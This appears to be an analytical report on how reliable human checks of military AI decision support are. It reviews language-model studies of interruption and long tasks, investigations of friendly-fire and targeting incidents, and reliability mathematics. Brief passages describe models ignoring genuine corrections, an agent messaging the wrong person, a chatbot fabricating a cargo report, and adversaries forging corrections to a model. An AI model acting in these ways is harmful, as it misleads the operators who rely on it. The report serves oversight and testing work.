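Asking a model to hurry could be worse. Wu and colleagues call it "panic" when a model gives up its reasoning almost immediately after the request. On problems from a US mathematics competition, OpenAI's openly published GPT-OSS-20B did this 30.5% of the time when the request came 30% of the way through, but only 4.6% of the time when it came at 90%. In a comparison of two model sizes, the larger GPT-OSS-120B did it more often than GPT-OSS-20B, at 52.8% versus 30.7%. On the hardest tasks, hurrying a model cut accuracy by up to 30%.

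Corrections caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they came late in the reasoning. The model often treated the correction as possibly fake and kept solving the original problem. A short added note, worded as the model's own reasoning and stating that the user had confirmed the update, removed this loss on the easier maths problems but only reduced it on harder ones.

That remedy would be risky in war. Every correction in the experiment was genuine, so any doubt about one counted against the model. An enemy who got into the data link could send false corrections, and software that treats every update as confirmed would accept them. A fair military test would mix genuine corrections with forged ones and measure how well the model tells them apart.

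Wu and colleagues could properly test only open models, because companies such as OpenAI don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning partway through. Instead, they had GPT-5.4-Mini write its reasoning as part of its answer. The same three problems appeared, but the model was far less capable in this mode, so the result is weak evidence about its normal behaviour. They also found the hurrying problem in Nemotron-3-Nano, a small Nvidia model. Palantir's Sankar named that model's family among those now used in Maven, but whether Maven uses the Nano version is not public.

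Interruptions are more complicated when the model is an agent, which takes actions as well as writing text. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave agents 165 tasks on simulated websites and interrupted them with new information about 60% of the way through. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 44%, and Mistral Large 3 23%.

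These figures don't show how much harm the interruptions did. Agents in the comparison group had to satisfy the updated request without ever receiving the new information, so most failed. For Opus, the update turned 70 failures into successes and only one success into a failure, which shows the information was useful. To measure the harm from interruption, researchers would have to give another group the full request at the start.

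*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) comes closer, because it compares changing requests with the same problem given all at once. Performance fell by as much as roughly 30% in relative terms. On software repair tasks, several agents, including one running GPT-5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls without finishing. For someone waiting on the result, such an agent would miss its deadline, much as an overloaded radar computer does.

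### Long histories and long tasks

A model that works for hours can reach the limit on how much input it can take. Many systems then replace the older material with a summary, a step called compaction, and continue. If the summary leaves out a detail, the model can no longer use it unless it can look it up again. This failure is easy to miss because the summary may still read well.

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested whether assistants still used the right evidence after long histories and after compaction. GPT-5 held up well, giving correct, properly supported answers to 76 of 100 questions in all three conditions. Smaller open models got much worse, and some indicated that they could answer when they lacked the right evidence. This difference could matter to armed forces that run small models on their own hardware near the front, where links to a data centre may fail.

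Long tasks also give errors more chances to occur and spread. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) gave agents 46 long computer tasks, such as reproducing an experiment. Agents often failed even though many individual steps were sound, because they could not keep making progress or reliably check that they had finished. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two changed anything outside the agent's workspace, and one of those was a message to the wrong person. A supervisor who checked ten of the 98 actions at random would have had about a 10% chance of seeing the message.

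### Civilian tests and fielded systems

All of these language-model tests used public models on civilian tasks, mostly with simulated users or no users. They don't show how the versions fielded by armed forces behave. Those versions may have different instructions, search tools, data and limits on what they can do, any of which could make them more or less reliable.

Manson told Texas Public Radio (2026) that parts of the Pentagon tell the model in their prompts to check that it isn't about to escalate. People there claimed this controls the errors rather well, but she thinks it needs continual testing. Chen and colleagues' results support her view, since a model may not follow an instruction in its input once the conversation has moved on.

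Jon Bateman, host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast, said while introducing an interview with Manson that the government won't tell the public how its main military AI systems work, or whether they work at all. Testers can use the civilian results to decide which faults to look for in a system like Maven, such as a withdrawn coordinate that reappears in a draft, but not to determine its error rate.

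## What have investigations of real incidents found?

Unlike laboratory tests, incident investigations examine failures of fielded systems operated by serving crews. But investigators can't repeat the event with a rested crew to see whether the outcome changes. They also know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. Their findings are usually good evidence of what a crew believed, but weaker evidence of why the crew believed it.

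### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly and recorded it climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But operators reported that it was descending towards the ship. One also linked it to a military code that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

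Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He wrote that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The operators expected an attack and apparently took the numbers as evidence of one. The consoles showed altitude as a number but not whether it was rising or falling, so an operator had to compare successive readings during a gunfight.

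The recordings show that the crew misread the display. Stress is a plausible reason, but investigators inferred it afterwards. A calmer operator could have caught the error from the same numbers.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait when software in the Patriot system guarding the base misidentified them as anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The battery fired in self-defence and killed both men in the trailing aircraft.

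US investigators concluded that the Tornado's identification friend or foe equipment (IFF) probably wasn't working. IFF sends a coded radio query, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) reports that Royal Air Force investigators also criticised Patriot's rules of engagement, its criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, and the crew's training. The crew also lacked the communications equipment to learn what others could see in the surrounding airspace. Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, adds that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area, and that a deliberate pause might have let the system correct its label or let the crew check the track another way.

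On 2 April, another Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that a superior had ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of the Patriot missile system in 2005. The review found that identification friend or foe (IFF) had performed very poorly, a problem already known from exercises, and that air-defence units shared too little information about what was in the sky. Crews ran Patriot largely automatically, and the Army had trained them to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles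 during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

With those numbers, even a tiny error rate makes a large share of the alarms false. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be wrong. The odds were worse for the Tornado. If the enemy has no anti-radiation missiles within range, every alarm for one is false, however good the software is.

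John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, blames the way the Army automated Patriot and trained its crews. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he argues that designers gave control functions to the software without properly considering what the crew could still do, and that training relied on routine drills when crews needed practice judging doubtful tracks. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla similarly complained that simulated air battles were so crowded they taught crews only to react.

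The board's findings and Hawley's both suggest that excessive trust in the software was a cause, but neither shows that the crews were tired or distracted. A more alert crew with the same training and the same label on the screen would probably have fired too.

### USS Gettysburg and its known faults

Shortly before 2.30 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected in time. The second missed another jet by about 100 feet. The Navy released a heavily redacted 152-page investigation report a year later.

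Gettysburg commanded air and missile defence for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. According to Shukla, it deployed with known problems in three systems that could have identified the jets: IFF, the Link 16 data network, and Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from ships and aircraft. The watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven IFF failures a day in the week before the shootdown, and the equipment failed another five times in the last five hours. The crew reset it each time and didn't report the failures to the strike group, whose standing orders required every ship to have fully working IFF.

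The IFF failures were intermittent. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that watchstanders described old IFF returns staying on the display, returns from the newest mode not appearing, and returns not matching the combined radar tracks. An operator who has just seen the equipment identify one aircraft has little reason to doubt it when the next aircraft shows no reply.

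The crew also had little practice with the strike group they were protecting, as the cruiser had operated with it on seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. One strike group official told investigators that they had never had time to find out what didn't work and try something else.

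On the night of 21 December, the group carried out its first strike on Houthi forces in Yemen. Gettysburg's crew took no part in planning it. Shukla writes that they had a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters and the zones in which ships and fighters might both engage. People across the watch team didn't understand when the jets would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond.

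### The minutes before Gettysburg fired

The cruiser lost Link 16 at about 6.15 p.m. Greenwich time, just as the strike aircraft were taking off, and got it back shortly after 9. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and the strike group reassigned some of its returning jets to hunt drones and missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the change surprised the cruiser's commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with concerns. Later, as aircraft returned to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed, although several fighters, tankers and a radar plane were still flying.

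A new team then took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew runs the air battle. At about the same time, the crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The radar plane overhead also had a radar fault, and the cruiser's IFF failed again. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault, and the returning jets appeared on their screens as unknown contacts.

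In Shukla's chronology, the cruiser detected two incoming tracks at 11.23 p.m. Greenwich time and fired at the first at 11.24, while Air Force Times puts both launches between 11.25 and 11.26. By either account, the crew had at most about two minutes before the first launch. The second missile followed about 40 seconds after the first. The leading jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier for landing. Its crew had switched off their electronic warfare equipment, and when they saw the launch, they first assumed the missile was meant for a drone.

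A missing IFF reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy when the equipment is unreliable. As an invented example, suppose the operators' other information gives a track a 20% chance of being an enemy missile, which would never reply. If working IFF fails to show a friendly reply 1% of the time, the absence of a reply raises the chance of a missile to 96%. If faulty IFF fails to show it 30% of the time, the chance rises only to 45%. A crew unaware of the fault could therefore greatly overestimate the chance of a missile. They could also treat two tracks without replies as confirming each other, even though one fault aboard the ship could hide both replies.

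The belief that every friendly aircraft had landed made matters worse. A crew that thinks no friendly jets are in the air will start by putting the chance that an aircraft is hostile well above one in five, and may take a missing reply as proof that it is.

The strike group also had a weak defence against a mistaken launch because it used "command by negation", which let a subordinate commander act without permission unless a superior countermanded the action. Gettysburg announced the engagement by radio, and silence counted as consent, much as it does when a Patriot crew doesn't veto a launch in automatic mode. At 11.25, the strike group's legal officer saw friendly symbols on what the crew had labelled a missile, and someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain did not order a stop for almost five minutes. An order would have had to come within about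 40 seconds of the first launch to prevent the second.

Accounts differ on why the second missile missed. AP reports that the ship stopped it shortly before impact. The jet's crew, who were accelerating to escape it, saw its motor burn out and felt the aircraft shake as it passed behind them. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire.

### What the Navy blamed

Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators mainly blamed the commanding officer, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had low situation awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, not voicing concerns and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry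 S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarises the causes as too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" (colleagues speaking up) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group.

This summary doesn't mention equipment, and The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, although its article also describes the IFF fault. The Navy's later actions suggest that the equipment mattered a good deal. Officials told reporters that the IFF problem involved software across the fleet, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing faults in Aegis. They also announced 15 changes to training.

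The commanding officer still had evidence that should have made him doubt the label. Investigators wrote that "multiple data points" indicated friendly aircraft. They judged his decision against all the information available to him, but the redactions make it hard to tell which of those data were on his screen, which only others on his team had, and which the crew could have found only by asking the carrier.

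Investigators found that the captain and his team had lost track of the situation. They attributed the crew's error to "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working, and to distractions on watch. The public accounts don't say who was distracted or by what, so nobody outside the Navy can judge how much harm they did. The watch change probably mattered more, because a new operator knows only what the previous one passes on, while an operator returning from an interruption has at least some memory of the task.

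Fatigue is a plausible factor, since the crew fired in the middle of the night after the group had spent hours fending off missiles and drones. Business Insider, which reviewed the investigation before its release, reports that it noted crew fatigue as a possible factor. But public accounts give no figures for the crew's sleep and don't link any particular mistake to tiredness. Investigators did name fatigue as a contributing factor in the Truman's collision with a merchant ship two months later, but that involved a different ship's crew.

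Even a fully rested watch could not have seen an IFF reply that the equipment failed to display, but it could have known the equipment was failing, because the previous watch had reset it repeatedly. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and limited practice, and that a proper assessment would have led people to question more.

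### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, friendly fire brought down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait. Press accounts attribute the shootdowns to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot. Little is public about what the pilot's instruments showed, what controllers told him or whether the American jets were answering IFF queries, so any claim that fatigue, distraction or trust in a machine caused the shootdowns is unsupported for now. One mistaken belief could have led to all three shootdowns, or an identification fault could have affected all three aircraft. These causes would need different remedies.

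### Lavender and the 20-second check

The next cases involve decision-support systems, which usually allow more time for checking. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, software that six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said was used to mark people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. The officers said that the check mainly confirmed that the target was a man, and that the army accepted Lavender's lists although its own sampling had found the software wrong in about 10% of cases.

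At that pace, an officer could review 180 names an hour, and 18 of them would be wrong at the reported error rate. Confirming that the target is a man would catch an error only if the software had picked a woman. It would not catch a man who had the same name as a fighter or had been given a fighter's old phone.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the relevant definitions under international law and its own rules. No public investigation has settled which account is right.

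The officers say their organisation made minimal checking its normal procedure. If that is accurate, even a rested, conscientious officer who followed the procedure would have approved most of the errors. Degraded attention is also plausible, since dozens of brief checks a day are monotonous, but the reporting contains no direct evidence of it.

### Minab: old data or too little time?

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, relaying Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports that 123 children were killed. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put the total death toll at more than 150. The Pentagon hasn't released its investigation, so the findings come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

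The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian military compound. Commercial satellite images showed that by 2017 it was walled off from the compound and had separate entrances, and images from 2018 showed a football pitch and brightly painted walls. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that a US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in an intelligence system. That system was not connected to the main database for developing targets, which still listed the site as military.

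Officials also blamed the pace of the campaign. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Staff had prepared targets beforehand, so this rate doesn't show how long each review took. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, another account of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the work that had taken hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the risk to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site before the attack.

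The same officials said some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It raised no warning about the school, which fits the definition of an omission error. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If Palantir is right, some users were relying on Maven for a check the company had never promised.

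The evidence for outdated data is stronger than the evidence for weakened checking. Satellite images, which don't depend on anyone's account, show a school years before the strike. Analysts reviewed the building again in later years, but nobody updated the main database. Those reviews took place before the war, so the pace of an air campaign can't explain the missed update. Even in 2026, spending more time with the same database would not have exposed the error.

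The pace could still have removed the last chance to catch the mistake. With more time, an analyst or a civilian-harm specialist might have opened a recent image and seen the pitch, or searched for the site and found a school operating openly, though it is unknown whether anyone would have. Degraded attention is therefore a plausible contributor, but "attention" may be the wrong word if the schedule and staffing cuts left nobody time to look.

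The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided to attack the school. Some headlines had blamed an AI error. The article also cites a Washington Post report that Maven was generating and ranking targets during the operation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority.

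The UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. In response, the White House dismissed the work of the UN Human Rights Council. This finding concerns legal responsibility and doesn't establish whether tempo or old data did more to cause the strike.

Bloomberg also reported, citing a person familiar with the changes, that Palantir added tools to Maven after the strike. The tools recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. They have already found some anomalies, which is encouraging, but the number found doesn't show how many they miss. They could have flagged Minab only if they had access to recent images or to the analyst's 2019 note. Staff who already expected Maven to catch old data may now assume a target is cleared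 if the tools don't flag it.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, US forces in the Middle East prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying components for nuclear weapons. CNN reported the incident on 18 September, citing four anonymous sources. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes CNN's findings in detail.

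An analyst at Special Operations Command had entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake. One source called the report "entirely false". CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

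The second use of AI probably did as much harm as the first. In the standard format, the chatbot's answer looked like the reports commanders were used to relying on, whereas in a chat window it would have looked provisional, and a colleague might have asked where it came from. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials treated it as regular intelligence, and that the US government has no single standard for checking AI-produced information. If the analyst didn't disclose how the report was made, even an attentive reader had little reason to suspect a chatbot.

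There is no public evidence that the analyst was tired, rushed or interrupted, so degraded attention is an unsupported explanation. Automation bias and complacency are both plausible, but CNN's account doesn't distinguish between them.

Public evidence for the whole episode is thin. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that Central Command didn't immediately respond to a request for comment, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN. The military has published no investigation. If the account is right, a late check worked when someone asked what the intelligence report was based on. There was time to ask because preparing to board a ship takes far longer than launching a missile.

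### Which errors could closer attention have caught?

The table separates evidence that operators could have noticed from information that they would have needed from elsewhere.

| Incident | Within the operators' reach | Missing or hidden | Role of degraded attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Altitude readings that showed a climb | A display of the trend | Misreading established, stress plausible |
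| Patriot, Tornado | No known threat of the type reported | An IFF reply and a wider air picture | Excessive trust supported, fatigue and distraction unsupported |
| Gettysburg | Signs of friendly aircraft, repeated IFF faults | IFF replies and a full strike plan | Lost situation awareness established, fatigue plausible |
| Kuwait | Unknown | Unknown | Unsupported |
| Lavender | Very little in 20 seconds | Time and a duty to examine the evidence | Plausible, with the facts disputed |
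| Minab | A school visible in satellite images | The 2019 note | Plausible |
| Chinese ship | Probably the analyst's own source material | For readers, the chatbot's role | Unsupported |

Vincennes is the only case in which better attention to the existing display would probably have been enough. On Gettysburg, attention could have helped if the crew had monitored the condition of the equipment as well as the tracks. The most useful fact for the new watch was that IFF had been failing all night, which they could not have learned by watching the two unknown contacts.

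To check the target at Minab, a reviewer would have had to look at a source outside the targeting database. The officials who stopped the boarding did something similar when they questioned the report. Alertness helps with this kind of check only if a person has the time, access and authority to make it. A Patriot crew with seconds to act and no link to the wider air picture had none of the three. At best, the crew could have held fire because the reported threat was unlikely.

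These cases can't show how often human checks succeed, because investigators study the aircraft that crews shot down, and usually nobody writes a report when an operator hesitates and an unknown track turns out to be friendly. Some mistakes also go uncounted because the target survives by luck. Business Insider reports that a German warship fired at a US drone over the Red Sea in February 2024, and the drone survived because the ship's radar malfunctioned.

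## How reliable are a person and an AI system together?

To find out how often a human check works, engineers treat the operators and the software as one unit, a human-machine team, and work out how often the whole unit fails. For software that recommends targets, the basic quantity is the chance that someone acts on a wrong recommendation:

P(acting on an error) = P(AI errs) × P(person misses the error | AI errs)

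The vertical bar means "given that". If the software is wrong 5% of the time and the analyst misses half of those errors, 2.5% of all recommendations are missed errors. Missing an error includes noticing it too late, as when a Patriot operator spots a friendly jet after the time to veto has run out.

Testers can measure the software's error rate by running it on targets they already know. The analyst's miss rate is harder to measure because it concerns only the recommendations the software got wrong. If an analyst approves 950 correct labels, the record looks the same whether they studied every image or none. Testing the analyst without the software doesn't solve this, because people can perform very differently with an aid, as Skitka's students did.

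### Errors that come in busy periods

The miss rate also depends on when the errors occur. In the illustrative example below, reviewers check 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. They catch 80% of the errors in quiet periods but only 30% in busy ones, when the software is also wrong more often.

| | Quiet periods | Busy periods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
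| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 21 | 25 |

Suppose a tester measures the reviewers only in quiet periods and finds that they miss 20% of errors. The tester would then expect 10 of the 50 errors to get through, but the actual number is 25.

A more careful tester might measure both periods and average the miss rates, weighting each by its number of recommendations. The average is then 32.5% (three-quarters of 20% plus a quarter of 70%), which predicts about 16 missed errors. That is still too low because the calculation treats the reviewers' lapses as independent of the software's errors, when 60% of those errors fall in the busy quarter of the work, where reviewers miss the most. Statisticians call this tendency of two rates to rise together covariance, and here it accounts for the other nine missed errors.

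Easy cases can mislead a tester even when the pace is realistic. If testers plant obvious mistakes, such as a bus labelled as a launcher, they learn little about how often analysts would miss the same mistake with an irrigation rig that looks like a launcher. The test has to use the kinds of errors that the software makes in the field.

The number of errors the testers plant also matters. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for a human reader. Fewer than 1% of the women screened had cancer, so a clinical trial included a much higher proportion of cancers to keep it reasonably short. They warn that the higher proportion may change how readers perform. An analyst who expects frequent errors will object more readily, so a test with many planted errors would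 probably overstate the catch rate.

### Correct recommendations that reviewers reject

Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. Suppose the same reviewers reject 3% of them in quiet periods and 10% in busy ones. They would reject about 22 in each kind of period, or 44 in total.

The team makes 69 wrong decisions, accepting 25 errors and rejecting 44 correct recommendations. Accepting all of the software's output would result in only 50. Review prevents 25 errors from being accepted but adds 44 wrong rejections, so it is still worthwhile if acting on an error is more than about 1.8 times as bad as rejecting a correct recommendation. Most people would put the ratio far higher for a planned strike on a building. In air defence, a wrong rejection can let a missile reach the ship, so it is less clear whether review is worthwhile.

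### One cause, two failures

In a common-cause failure, a single event or condition makes part of a system and its backup fail together. Fog can make the vision model mislabel the launcher and also hide the details that would have shown the analyst the mistake. An outdated database entry is more serious, because an analyst who checks the software's output against the same entry will miss the error every time.

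*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes models of this problem in systems with backup parts. If the parts' failure rates rise and fall with the same conditions, the system is less reliable than it would be if the parts failed independently, even when neither part influences the other.

A second reviewer therefore helps less than one would expect from the overall miss rate. In the example, each reviewer misses half of the 50 errors overall, but 70% of those in busy periods. Even if the two work independently within each period, adding the second reviewer only reduces the number of errors that get through from 25 to between 15 and 16, nearly all of them in busy periods. The number would fall to 12.5 if each reviewer missed half of the errors in every period.

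If an automated cross-check that catches 60% of errors at any pace replaces the second reviewer, only 10 errors get through, even though that reviewer catches 67.5% of errors averaged over all the recommendations. Littlewood shows that, in theory, deliberately different parts can do even better than independent ones. For that, the cross-check would have to perform best when the remaining reviewer performs worst.

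Dependence can also arise because the software influences the person, as in automation bias. Strigini and colleagues point out that trial data may not distinguish this influence from the effect of cases that are hard for both. If readers miss more cancers when the software also misses them, they may be relying on its marks, or those cancers may be harder to see. Changing how the software presents its results might reduce reliance, but would do little for images that are hard to read.

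### Targets the software never finds

The formula for wrong recommendations doesn't cover a launcher that the software overlooks. Strigini and colleagues use one that does:

P(team misses target) = P(AI finds it) × P(person misses it | AI finds it) + P(AI misses it) × P(person misses it | AI misses it)

They illustrate it with figures they call realistic in scale but don't attribute to any product. In easy cases, which make up 90% of cancers in the field, the software misses 7% of cancers. The reader misses 14% of the cancers the software marks and 18% of those it doesn't. In difficult cases, the software misses 41%, and the reader misses 40% of the cancers the software marks and 90% of those it doesn't.

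| Software | Cancers the team misses |
|---|---|
| Original | 18.9% |
| Ten times fewer misses on easy cases | 18.7% |
| Ten times fewer misses on difficult cases | 17.1% |
| No misses at all | 16.6% |

The last row follows from the same figures. Improving the software on the common, easy cases barely helps, because the reader does about equally well on them with or without a mark. Even with perfect software, the team would still miss one cancer in six, because readers sometimes dismiss cancers the software has correctly marked.

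In Maven, the person probably misses almost every target that has no yellow box. Better detection would therefore help much more than it does in breast screening, where a reader looks at the whole X-ray anyway.

### Estimating human error without a trial

Engineers who have no measured error rate for an operator can estimate one with human reliability analysis, a set of methods developed largely for nuclear power plants. One of the most widely used is SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The analyst starts with a base error rate of 1% for diagnosing a situation or 0.1% for carrying out an action. The analyst then rates eight conditions, including available time, stress and fitness for duty, and multiplies the base rate by a factor for each.

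Checking a label is closest to diagnosis. These are some of SPAR-H's standard multipliers for it:

| Condition | Multiplier | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1% |
| High stress | 2 | 2% |
| Reduced fitness, such as fatigue | 5 | 5% |
| Barely enough time | 10 | 10% |
| Missing or misleading instruments | 50 | 50% |

For a tired, stressed analyst with barely enough time, the multipliers come to 2 × 5 × 10 = 100, which would raise the error rate to 100%. More extreme combinations would exceed 100%, which is impossible. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses

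p = bM / [b(M − 1) + 1]

where b is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers. The estimate for this analyst is then about 50%.

SPAR-H has no separate factor for interruptions, but the NRC's newer method does. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes this method. The NRC lists 20 factors for it, including "multi-tasking, interruption, and distraction", mental fatigue, and time pressure and stress.

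These methods also adjust for dependence, usually with equations from THERP, an older method whose handbook dates from 1983. If a person has failed at one task, THERP raises the estimated chance that they fail at the next. With a base rate of 1%, the estimate rises to 6% for low dependence, 15% for moderate, 50% for high and 100% for complete. An assessor could treat the software's wrong label as the earlier failure, but the estimate would then depend almost entirely on which level the assessor chose.

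### Do the estimates match real crews?

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared predicted error rates with the performance of licensed nuclear operators. Fourteen crews handled simulated accidents at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of specialists used various methods to make the predictions without seeing the results.

The predicted error rates for a single task differed by a factor of up to about 100 in one type of accident and about 10 in the other, even after the researchers excluded the highest and lowest. No method consistently overestimated or underestimated error rates, so an assessor couldn't correct the predictions by adding a fixed margin. Some predictions were too low for the hardest tasks. A few teams had noticed what made those tasks difficult but didn't raise their predicted error rates to match.

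The experiments also showed how much bad information can matter. All 14 crews were able to find and isolate a leaking steam generator in the ordinary version of one task, but seven of the 14 couldn't when the radiation readings that help reveal the leak also failed.

In another scenario, two of three water-level gauges gave false readings, so the displayed levels would never reach the point at which the crew had to start emergency cooling. Of the ten crews analysed, three started cooling in time, but two of those did so because of a different reading. Only one crew recognised that the gauges were wrong. The crews were trained professionals in a realistic control room, although they worked with one operator fewer than usual.

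The crews that started cooling late still started it before the simulated reactor core was damaged. Most of the teams predicting crew performance had expected crews who missed the first deadline to be much more likely to miss the next one. The NRC concluded that new information can offset an earlier failure, which the usual equations for dependence between failures don't reflect well. A targeting cell might recover in the same way if a new image arrived before the strike, but not if everyone kept using the old one.

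NRC later repeated the comparison at a US plant simulator and reached largely the same conclusions.

Critics object that the multipliers are expert judgment presented as measurements. Boring and Blackman (2007) traced most of SPAR-H's multipliers to THERP, so agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for either. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write that THERP's dependence levels never had a documented technical basis. THERP's handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but assessors have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

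Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the mistakes of student operators on a simplified reactor simulator. Their eight estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, on a scale where THERP's levels are 0, 5, 14, 50 and 100%. This suggests that dependence can be much stronger than THERP's lower levels, but each estimate comes from only one or two students who failed both tasks. Yang and Park also assumed a base error rate of 0.1%, taken from SPAR-H, although students failed some of the tasks up to a third of the time. For one pair of tasks, using the students' own failure rate on the second task would lower the estimate from 53% to about 30%. Yang and Park call the results preliminary.

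Human reliability analysis still has some value. Taken together, the predictions in the Halden study ranked the hardest steam-generator tasks in the right order, although individual methods often didn't. Armed forces could reasonably use such methods to choose which conditions to test, but an estimate that might be wrong by a factor of 10 can't show that a team is safe enough.

### How many trials would be enough?

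Testing a team directly avoids expert judgment but takes many trials. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 299 trials. A team that completes 299 trials without failing therefore has a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. If it fails once, the same conclusion requires 473 trials.

Those trials have to represent the conditions in which the team will work. If testers want to cover busy and quiet periods, rested and tired reviewers, and good and degraded data, there are eight combinations, and testing each one separately takes 8 × 299 = 2,392 trials. Pooling them would take fewer trials but might hide the worst combination. If only 30 of 299 pooled trials involved tired reviewers with degraded data in a busy period, a perfect score would show only that the failure rate under those conditions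 was below about 10%.

The number of trials needed also depends on what the testers want to prove. To show that fewer than 1% of recommendations are errors that someone acts on, they can use ordinary recommendations. If 5% of these are wrong, 299 trials will include only about 15 errors. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of errors, the testers need 299 trials that each contain an error. At the natural rate of 5%, reviewers would have to check about 5,980 recommendations, which would take about 200 hours at 2 minutes each. Covering all eight conditions would take about 1,600 hours.

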